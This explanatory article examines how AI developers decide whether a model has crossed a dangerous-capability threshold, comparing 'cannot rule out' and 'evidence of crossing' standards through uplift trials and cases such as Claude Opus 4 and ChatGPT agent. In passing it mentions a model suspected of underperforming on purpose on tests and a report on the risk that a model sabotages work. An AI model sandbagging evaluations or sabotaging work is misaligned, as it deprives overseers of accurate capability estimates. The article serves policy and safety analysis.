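# "Cannot Rule Out" and "Evidence of Crossing": How AI Developers Decide Whether a Model Has Reached a Capability Threshold

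## How developers decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which an AI developer promises stronger safeguards. These safeguards are measures against misuse of the model, theft of the model, or unauthorised action by it. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Google all publish policies with such thresholds. Most of these thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. Before releasing a new model, the developer has to make a threshold determination, which is a formal decision about whether the model has reached a threshold.

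Suppose a new model answers biology test questions about laboratory technique about as well as a trained virologist and can usually find the mistake in a failed protocol. The developer's threshold is whether the model could help a novice make a weapon. Nobody knows whether it could, because someone with all the right answers may still fail in the lab, and no company can test this directly by giving a novice the model and dangerous material. The company wants to release the model, so it must decide whether the model has crossed the threshold despite this uncertainty.

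The biology test in this case is a proxy evaluation, which measures something that stands in for the dangerous ability. The biology tests in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, cover five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Some questions are about troubleshooting laboratory work. Other tests check whether the model can use tools directly, for example to order precursor materials online.

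The company wants to know the model's uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Uplift depends on which tools people are assumed to have without the model. OpenAI assumes the tools available in 2021, before chatbots of this kind were on the market, so a model can cross its biology threshold even if it adds nothing to what a rival's chatbot already offers.

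A test also has to draw out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous questions, and a model that refuses scores badly however much it knows. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by a research organisation that tests AI models, lists full elicitation as one of the elements these policies share. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps). Even so, it treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. A good score shows that the model can do the task in the test, but a bad score may only show that the testers failed to draw out the ability.

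A trigger score is a test score, fixed in advance, that prompts closer review when a model reaches it. OpenAI calls it an "indicative threshold" and Google calls it an "alert threshold", terms that are easy to confuse with the capability threshold. Reaching a trigger score, such as 70% on a set of questions, is not the same as reaching the capability threshold, which is the ability to help a novice make a weapon.

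### The names of the levels

OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines both levels separately for three kinds of ability.

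| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, with tools attached, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
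| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024 | Fully automates AI research. The signs are a superhuman research agent, or a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability, and suitable security while it develops the model. For one with Critical capability, it requires sufficient safeguards from development onward, even if it has no plans to release the model.

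Anthropic's best-known labels, its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), instead refer to sets of safeguards, with higher numbers for stronger protection. In its log of changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) describes ASL-3 as a security standard and a deployment standard to which it must upgrade when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. ASL-2 is the ordinary set of safeguards below that, and ASL-4 is the next set up, for abilities that ASL-3 would not adequately cover. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold above the ASL-3 range for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. So the statement that a model "is ASL-3" describes how Anthropic protects it and does not establish whether anyone has found the dangerous ability in the model.

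CB-1 and CB-2, which Anthropic began using in 2026, are capability thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and in May it revised the novel weapons threshold to match the feared scenario more closely. Anthropic's AI R&D-4 is also a capability threshold, despite the similarity of its name to ASL-4, and it applies to models that can automate AI research.

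Google defines a Critical Capability Level as a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation measures. Google calls all such thresholds "Critical", while OpenAI uses the word only for the higher of its two, so the labels are not equivalent.

### How OpenAI reaches a determination

OpenAI has described its procedure from beginning to end. It first asks whether a planned deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold for which it has not already documented safeguards. Such deployments include every frontier model meant for outside use, any internal-only agent that is a substantial advance, and some changes to existing models, such as letting customers retrain them.

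Every model in scope then goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. These are proxy evaluations with trigger scores. The company also has slower, more expensive "deep dives" to check whether the automated results mean what they seem to mean. These are attempts by human experts to get dangerous help out of the model, studies in a real laboratory, and assessments by outside organisations.

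Staff compile the results of the automated tests in a Capabilities Report, with any observations that bear on how to read them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group has three main options:

1. It can determine that the model has crossed the threshold, and recommend the corresponding safeguards.
2. It can determine that the model has not crossed, and recommend no further action.
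3. It can ask for a deep dive, if it needs more evidence before making a recommendation.

OpenAI mentions the second option only for cases in which the automated tests stayed below their trigger scores, and even then the group "may", but need not, conclude that the model is below the threshold. Scores above the trigger would seem to leave the first and third options, though OpenAI says the next steps "can include" those listed, so the list is probably not exhaustive. No single score decides the determination, which reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about how good the tests were.

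If safeguards are required, a second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how the harm could occur, the measures against each route to it, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient.

All of this is advice to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse decisions. Within the company, the person who settles a doubtful case is therefore also responsible for the business that is waiting for the release.

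This is version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, and it still appears to be in force in December 2026. OpenAI has promised a successor but does not seem to have published one. In May, OpenAI wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the framework would evolve, but gave no date. In late September, it still described a framework for its newer practices as work in progress in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

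The newest account of the process is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). A model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from internal use to release. OpenAI's determinations of whether the protections at each stage are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That sounds looser than version 2, under which the group receives every Capabilities Report, but the process for threshold determinations may well be unchanged, since the passage is about protections.

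### Findings, levels and safeguards

Announcements about thresholds tend not to separate what the testers found, what level the company assigned, and which safeguards it applied. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the 1 September announcement about the model Astra, gives enough detail to distinguish them.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 newer, high-severity flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a complete attack that ran commands on the host computer once someone opened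 a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

OpenAI assigned Astra the Critical level. The first of the two alternative conditions for that level refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but the expert assessments OpenAI describes covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether those results extended to "many" systems. Its judgement is probably sound, given Astra's performance elsewhere, but another company could have asked for more evidence after seeing the same results.

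The safeguards included training to refuse harmful cyber requests, monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, and restricting the advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Some of these protections predated the determination. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated only that the company could not "rule out" critical capabilities. Later that month, OpenAI reported that it had required monitoring from 7 August whenever Astra ran with tools, and that it had "determined that Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability". OpenAI had concluded that Astra might have crossed the threshold, without finding that it had, and acted on that uncertainty.

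A developer makes a precautionary designation when it applies a threshold's safeguards to a model without finding that the model has reached that threshold. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it for ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

Developers can also take extra measures when they determine that a model is below the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work, as it had earlier promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Someone who knew only about the report could wrongly conclude that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

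News coverage often leads with the level alone, and a typical example is CNA's November headline, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Readers have to look below the headline to learn that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity, and that only vetted customers could have it.

### Two ways to count doubt

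In the biology case from the beginning, the model's scores are above the trigger, the experts disagree about what the scores mean, and nobody has studied novices. The company's next step depends on whether it follows the "cannot rule out" standard or the "evidence of crossing" standard.

When the evidence does not show whether a model has reached the threshold, a developer using the rule-out standard treats the model as over it, while a developer using the evidence-of-crossing standard treats the model as below it.

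The two standards often give the same answer. If a model fails elementary laboratory questions after months of serious elicitation, it is below the threshold under both. If a careful study finds that novices complete the difficult steps with the model but not without it, the model is above the threshold under both. The standards can give different answers when the evidence is less clear. On the same evidence, the company with good scores and divided experts has to apply the safeguards under the "cannot rule out" standard but not under the "evidence of crossing" standard.

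Let *p* be the company's honest estimate of the probability that its model has crossed the threshold. A company using the rule-out standard treats the model as below the threshold only if *p* is less than some low number *a*, say 5%. A company using the evidence-of-crossing standard treats the model as over the threshold only if *p* is greater than some high number *b*, say 90%. The two companies decide differently whenever *p* is from *a* to *b*. With these illustrative figures, a model at 40% is over the threshold for the first company and below it for the second. Better tests help by moving *p* closer to 0 or 100%.

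Neither standard is a single fixed rule. Nobody can be completely certain that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, so a company that promises to apply safeguards unless it can rule out a crossing must still decide how much doubt to accept. A company that accepts only a 1% chance of a crossing will apply safeguards to many models that a company accepting a 20% chance would release without them, and both could truthfully claim to follow the rule-out standard.

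OpenAI sets neither number in version 2 and does not state explicitly whether doubt should count for or against finding that a model has crossed a threshold. Several passages favor caution. The company treats test results as a lower bound on a model's ability, and it starts work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross, before any formal determination. If it suspects a model of underperforming on purpose, one option is to assume a conservative upper bound on its ability. But none of these passages specifies what the Safety Advisory Group should conclude if experts are still divided after the deep dive.

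## Why the same test result can lead to opposite decisions

In a statistical hypothesis test, the analyst starts with an assumption and rejects it only if the data would be very unlikely were it true. If the data are sparse or mixed, the assumption stands. The two threshold standards work the same way. A developer using the rule-out standard starts by assuming that its model has reached the threshold, while one using the evidence-of-crossing standard starts by assuming that it has not.

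Under either standard, a developer can mistakenly clear a dangerous model or restrict a harmless one. A hypothesis test sets a fixed limit only on how often the developer rejects the starting assumption when it is true. At the usual 5% level, a developer using the rule-out standard would clear a model that has reached the threshold at most one time in twenty, provided the test measures the right thing. How often it restricts harmless models has no fixed limit and depends on how good its tests are. Under the evidence-of-crossing standard, the fixed limit applies to restricting harmless models, and how often the developer clears dangerous ones depends on the quality of its tests.

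| | Rule-out standard | Evidence-of-crossing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | The model has reached the threshold | The model is below the threshold |
| Mistake with a fixed limit | Clearing a dangerous model | Restricting a harmless model |
| Mistake that becomes more common with small tests | Restricting a harmless model | Clearing a dangerous model |
| Decision on unclear data | Apply the safeguards | Do not apply them |

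US agencies use both assumptions in their guidance on radioactive contamination. In Scenario A, inspectors assume that a site is too contaminated to release until measurements show otherwise, and in Scenario B, they assume that it is clean enough until measurements show otherwise. The US Environmental Protection Agency Science Advisory Board's *Review of Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual, Revision 2* (2022) supported including Scenario B, but agreed that the manual should recommend it only where Scenario A is infeasible. Scenario A is infeasible when the permitted level is close to zero, because measurements can hardly show that a site is below such a limit. Inspectors who use Scenario B must also show afterwards that their survey had enough statistical power, meaning a high enough chance of detecting a site that should have failed. The evidence-of-crossing standard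 does not itself require a check of statistical power, though a developer could add one.

### Why failing to find an effect does not show its absence

Researchers usually study uplift with a superiority trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. They start by assuming that the model makes no difference. If the gap between the groups is large enough to be surprising under that assumption, they call it statistically significant.

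A gap that is not significant is much harder to interpret. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) explains that such a result does not directly support the assumption of no difference, because the study may have been too small to detect one. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The trial had 100 patients, but a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

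Researchers need another kind of trial to show that a difference is small. In an equivalence trial, they decide in advance on a margin, the largest difference they would accept as unimportant, and then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that margin in either direction. In a non-inferiority trial, they check only one direction, for example whether a cheaper treatment is worse than the standard one by more than the margin.

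The rule-out standard works like a non-inferiority trial, with the capability threshold as the margin. The developer has to show that the upper end of the confidence interval for uplift is below the threshold, which is possible even for a model that clearly helps people. If the threshold is a doubling of the success rate, an interval of 1.1 to 1.5 times rules out a crossing even though the uplift is statistically significant. An interval of 0.5 to 5 times includes the threshold, so it doesn't rule out a crossing, even though the uplift is not significant.

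Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights have written something close to the evidence-of-crossing standard as a statistical rule (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). They had 527 people with little relevant training plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some had only ordinary internet search, and some planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

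The rule counts uplift as "material" only if, on at least one measure, the gain is both statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's scale. Both conditions must hold for new plans and for revised ones. The researchers also made the significance test stricter to account for the number of comparisons, which reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss.

Only the radiological plans met the rule, and the developers added protections in that area and retested the model before wider deployment. For biological and nuclear plans, Gupta and colleagues reported no material uplift, which under their rule means only that the data did not establish a large enough gain. To conclude that any gain was smaller than 10% of the scale, they would need the upper end of the interval to be below 10%.

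The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, draws a more doubtful inference. Reflection ran a small trial of whether its model, Beam, gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a rival model, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection wrote that, given the small sample and a significant outlier, it could "only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". Low scores on the plans might support that conclusion, but the small sample and the outlier make it less certain. A comparison between two models also does not show, by itself, how much either one adds to an internet search.

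### A worked example with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

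The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless materials in place of dangerous ones. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

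The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with the models greatly reducing novices' success rate or more than doubling it.

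The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. They calculated that, at the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The interval for the main measure has the same upper end but comes from a different calculation.) People with AI access also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

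Suppose a developer had set its capability threshold at 2 times, meaning that a model reaches it by doubling novices' success on a typical task. This number is hypothetical and comes from neither the trial nor any developer's policy.

- Under the rule-out standard, the upper end of the interval has to be below 2. It is 2.62, so the developer has not ruled out a crossing and must apply the safeguards.
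- Under the evidence-of-crossing standard, the lower end has to be above 2. It is 0.74, so the developer has not shown a crossing and need not apply them.

The interval also allows a rough estimate of *p*, the probability that the models have crossed this invented threshold. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a common assumption for ratios, *p* is about 13%. The approximation seems reasonable because it also puts the probability of any uplift at about 85%, close to the 85.5% that the researchers calculated from their full model. With the illustrative limits of 5% and 90% from the previous section, 13% is too high to rule out a crossing and far too low to establish one.

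All this assumes that the tasks were a good stand-in for making a weapon, and the interval does not account for uncertainty about that assumption. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the laboratory trial with a study of eight sets of biology tasks done on a computer, in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. A developer that used the computer tasks as its proxy evaluation, with the same threshold of 2, might well find that its model had crossed that threshold.

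The trial may also understate what people could do with more practice, since 40% of the group with AI models never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The models tested are also more than a year old, so the 13% is weak evidence about the ones developers are releasing now.

### What small tests can exclude

Many tests of dangerous abilities are much smaller than this trial, and some end without a single success. If a model's true success rate is *q* and the attempts are independent, the probability of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The highest success rate still reasonably compatible with such a result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *q* gives the 95% upper bound:

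*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten attempts, the bound is about 26%. A model that succeeds on one attempt in four would still fail all ten in about one test out of 18.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Quick estimate, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The quick estimate in the last column is the "rule of three", which drug safety researchers use when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends it for samples over 30 but warns that seeing no cases does not show that a treatment is harmless. It also advises reviewers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects.

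For AI, that question is mostly about elicitation. If a model refuses a dangerous request 1,000 times, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.3% on how often the model complies, not on how often it could succeed if it tried. The attempts also have to be independent. Thirty attempts with nearly the same prompt may all fail for the same reason and so provide little more information than one.

### Who benefits from a weak test

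Suppose a developer's threshold is a 5% success rate among novices, another invented figure. The developer tests ten novices with its model and all of them fail. Under the rule-out standard, it has to apply the safeguards because the true rate could be as high as 26%. It could avoid them by running a larger study in which 59 novices all failed, which would bring the upper bound on the true rate below 5%. A developer that believes its model is safe therefore has a reason to pay for better evidence.

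Under the evidence-of-crossing standard, the ten failures are enough for the developer to release the model without the extra safeguards. A larger study could not improve the developer's position and might worsen it. The developer therefore benefits from weak testing, unless it has another reason to test well, such as protecting its reputation or satisfying a regulator.

Radiation inspectors face the same asymmetry. EPA's *Evaluate the Survey Results*, a chapter of a 2009 manual on checking materials and equipment for radioactivity, describes the effect of too little statistical power in a survey. Inspectors hold back more clean items if they start by assuming contamination, and release more contaminated items if they start by assuming the items are clean.

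The old US law on industrial chemicals, which Congress amended in 2016, also provides some evidence of how companies behave under such rules. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2007 that the law required the Environmental Protection Agency to demonstrate a risk before it could regulate a chemical, whereas European law generally made companies responsible for ensuring that their chemicals were safe. In 2009 GAO added that the US law did not require toxicity tests for the roughly 700 new chemicals that came onto the market each year, and that companies generally did not do such tests voluntarily. The parallel is imperfect because AI developers publish policies committing themselves to testing, but it suggests that companies test less when missing evidence counts in their favour.

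The rule-out standard does not guard against every kind of weak test, however. Having too few participants widens the interval, which makes a crossing harder to rule out. Poor elicitation instead lowers the estimate itself, so a large but careless study can produce a narrow interval around a value that is too low. Axelsson describes a similar problem in medicine, where badly delivered treatments look more alike than they are. A researcher who wants to show that two treatments are equivalent can therefore gain from running the trial badly, and a developer that wants to rule out a crossing has the same incentive to elicit poorly.

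One response is to require a result well below the threshold. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify claims that their systems are safe, argues that a developer relying on a model's inability to cause harm must show a large margin of safety, because changes after release, such as better scaffolds, could make the model more capable than it was in the tests. A margin also leaves some room for poor elicitation. However, a large margin becomes hard to demonstrate once models score near the top of the available tests.

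### Calculating how much doubt to accept

Altman and Bland thought it was usually reasonable to reject a new medical treatment until there was positive evidence for it. They were less comfortable waiting for evidence when public health was at stake, and asked whether a lack of evidence was a good enough reason not to act. A mistake has different consequences in the two situations. If a developer can estimate those consequences, it can work out how likely it must be that a model has crossed the threshold before safeguards are worthwhile.

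Let *C* be the loss from applying safeguards to a model that turns out to be harmless, including spending on security, the delay, and the loss to legitimate biologists whose questions the model refuses. Let *L* be the harm the safeguards would prevent if the model has crossed the threshold, minus the losses the safeguards cause. *L* excludes harm that would happen with or without the safeguards, because it doesn't affect the choice.

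If the developer does nothing, it makes a costly mistake only if the model has crossed, and the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it applies the safeguards, it makes a mistake only if the model has not crossed, and the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. It should apply them when doing nothing has the higher expected loss:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Rearranging this gives the rule:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

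If the averted harm is 50 times the cost of needless safeguards, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%. If the harm is only twice the cost, the cut-off is 1/3, or about 33%. The 13% estimate from the laboratory example is between these cut-offs, so a developer that accepts the first ratio should apply the safeguards and one that accepts the second should not, even though they agree about the evidence.

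Readers can also use the rule to work out what trade-off a given standard implies. A developer that applies safeguards whenever *p* is above 5% is acting as if the harm they would avert were 19 times as bad as applying them needlessly. One that waits until *p* is above 90% is acting as if needless safeguards were nine times as bad as the harm they would avert. Waiting that long could make sense if the safeguards would avert very little harm, for example because people could get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. It is hard to defend if the safeguards work and the possible harm is thousands of deaths.

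In practice, nobody knows *C* or *L* well. To estimate *L*, a developer would have to judge how many people might try to use the model for an attack, how many would succeed because of it, how many victims there would be, and how often the safeguards would stop them. There are few past cases to learn from, and two careful analysts could easily disagree by a factor of 25, which is the difference between the two ratios above. The harm from lost research is also hard to estimate. The formula also includes only two options, acting now or not acting at all, whereas a developer can often delay the release and test further.

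Even a developer with good estimates may use an *L* that is too low from the public's point of view, because most of the victims of an attack would be outsiders. Suppose that safeguards would avert total harm of 50 times *C*, but that the developer would suffer only one twenty-fifth of that harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation. If the developer also bears the whole of *C*, its ratio of *L* to *C* is 2 and its cut-off is 33%, while the cut-off for society is 2%. At a 13% chance of a crossing, the safeguards would be worthwhile for the public but not for the developer.

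## The case for acting when a crossing cannot be ruled out

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, sets out the rule-out standard. Anthropic promised to test each notably more capable model and show that it was far enough below every capability threshold for the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards to remain appropriate. If the company could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

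The threshold that mattered most that year was CBRN-3 (the letters stand for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. To clear a model, Anthropic had to do four things:

1. Make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could use the model to cause harm.
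2. Run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that faults in the tests did not explain the results.
3. Show that researchers could not get sufficiently useful dangerous help out of a version without safety training, given the tools and retraining that a realistic attacker could afford.
4. Forecast, informally, how far further training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next full round of testing.

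A failure on any of these left the model uncleared, so poor tests alone could prevent Anthropic from clearing a weak model. In a footnote, Anthropic predicted that there might be a "substantial period" in which it could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction, even though models were not demonstrably close to the threshold. The policy contains no figure for how much doubt is acceptable. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the case was good enough.

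If Anthropic acted as though a model had crossed a threshold, it had to upgrade to ASL-3 and then confirm, by the same kind of assessment, that the model did not need ASL-4. Without that check, a company could apply one level of safeguards as a precaution and never examine whether the model needed the next. Anthropic has since come to doubt whether thresholds of this kind work, but this rule was in force when it released Claude Opus 4 later that May.

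### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had cleared Claude Sonnet 3.7 for ASL-2, but it had seen some improvement on proxy tasks for biological weapons and thought that later models would soon be near or over the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before it had to be, and it expected the first version of the protections to need a lot of refinement.

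In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model), Anthropic instead emphasized its inability to rule out the threshold, which it wrote "led to" the precautionary decision. Both accounts can be true. The company had prepared the safeguards in advance, and the test results then gave it no reason to leave them off.

Anthropic divides its tests into two kinds. Any dangerous model should pass a rule-out test, so a low score suggests that the model is not dangerous. A rule-in test is harder to pass, and a high score is a sign that the model has crossed the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually require trials with people and are much harder to run.

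In the main human trial, groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, and other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. Anthropic had judged that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk.

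| Test | Anthropic's cut-offs | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon acquisition plans (control group 25%) | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant risk from 5× | 42%, or 1.70× | 63%, or 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

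Opus 4 gave an uplift of 2.53 times, which was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but Anthropic found it too close to the line to rule out a crossing. The groups were small, which supports that judgement. The published margins are plus or minus 13 percentage points for both the control and Opus 4 groups. If these are 95% confidence limits, the uplift could have been anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4 times. If they are standard deviations among nine participants, the range is about 1.8 to 3.6. Both ranges include 2.8. Assuming a bell curve, as in the laboratory example, the probability that the true uplift on this task was above 2.8 is roughly one in three for Opus 4 and 5% or less for Sonnet 4.

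The upper cut-off, five times the control group's score, was impossible to reach in this trial if the highest possible score was 100%. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, pointed out that the control group scored 25%, which puts the cut-off at 125%. Anthropic offered an alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means the gap between the groups, it would have required a score of 105%. A company that waited for this trial to show significant additional risk might have waited indefinitely, however capable its model was.

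The other evidence was mixed. The two virology tasks tested whether an AI agent could work through the design and laboratory steps for acquiring a virus, and Opus 4 scored above the rule-in line on one. It did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the knowledge questions, although Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. No model completed the task of designing viral DNA that would escape gene synthesis companies' screening.

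Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also spent three days trying to get dangerous help out of the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested".

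In its announcement, Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required ASL-3 protections and might remove them if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. One commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how the company distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had. The safeguards on launch day would have been the same either way. The difference was that Anthropic was still testing and, because it had not claimed a crossing, could go back to ASL-2 without withdrawing a finding.

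Anthropic also had to rule out ASL-4, which covers help to state weapons programmes, and did so on less evidence. One specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days with Opus 4 and found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 at helping experts with novel weapons. Opus 4 scored 0.45 on a set of creative biology questions, against 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic treated as weak evidence. All the models scored clearly below the rule-out line on four of six computational biology tasks. This evidence seems enough if Opus 4 was far from the threshold, as Anthropic believed, but would not have been enough for a close case.

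Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released at the same time, stayed at ASL-2. The Deloitte testers saw some improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but not enough to increase harm. Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both virology tasks, which put it in the middle zone where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation. Anthropic commented only that the model was below the rule-in line. The trial participants had also used an earlier, probably less capable version of Sonnet 4. Keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 still looks reasonable, because it was well behind Opus 4 on every comparison except the knowledge questions, where the two tied. But a stricter company applying the same written rule could have given both models ASL-3 protections.

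### ChatGPT agent and its successors

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later. ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, can research a question across many websites, operate a browser and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company decided to treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, which it had not done for any earlier product. OpenAI defines that level as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and says it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

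OpenAI had prepared for this. In June it had announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*. The announcement, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, describes work with biosecurity experts on the safeguards and an investment in uplift studies in real laboratories.

The test results did not point clearly in either direction:

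- On 350 questions about what had gone wrong in virology experiments, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. All of them, including the much older GPT-4o, were already above the average human score of 40%.
- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than OpenAI's other models but lower than the median of 42% among 19 scientists with PhDs.
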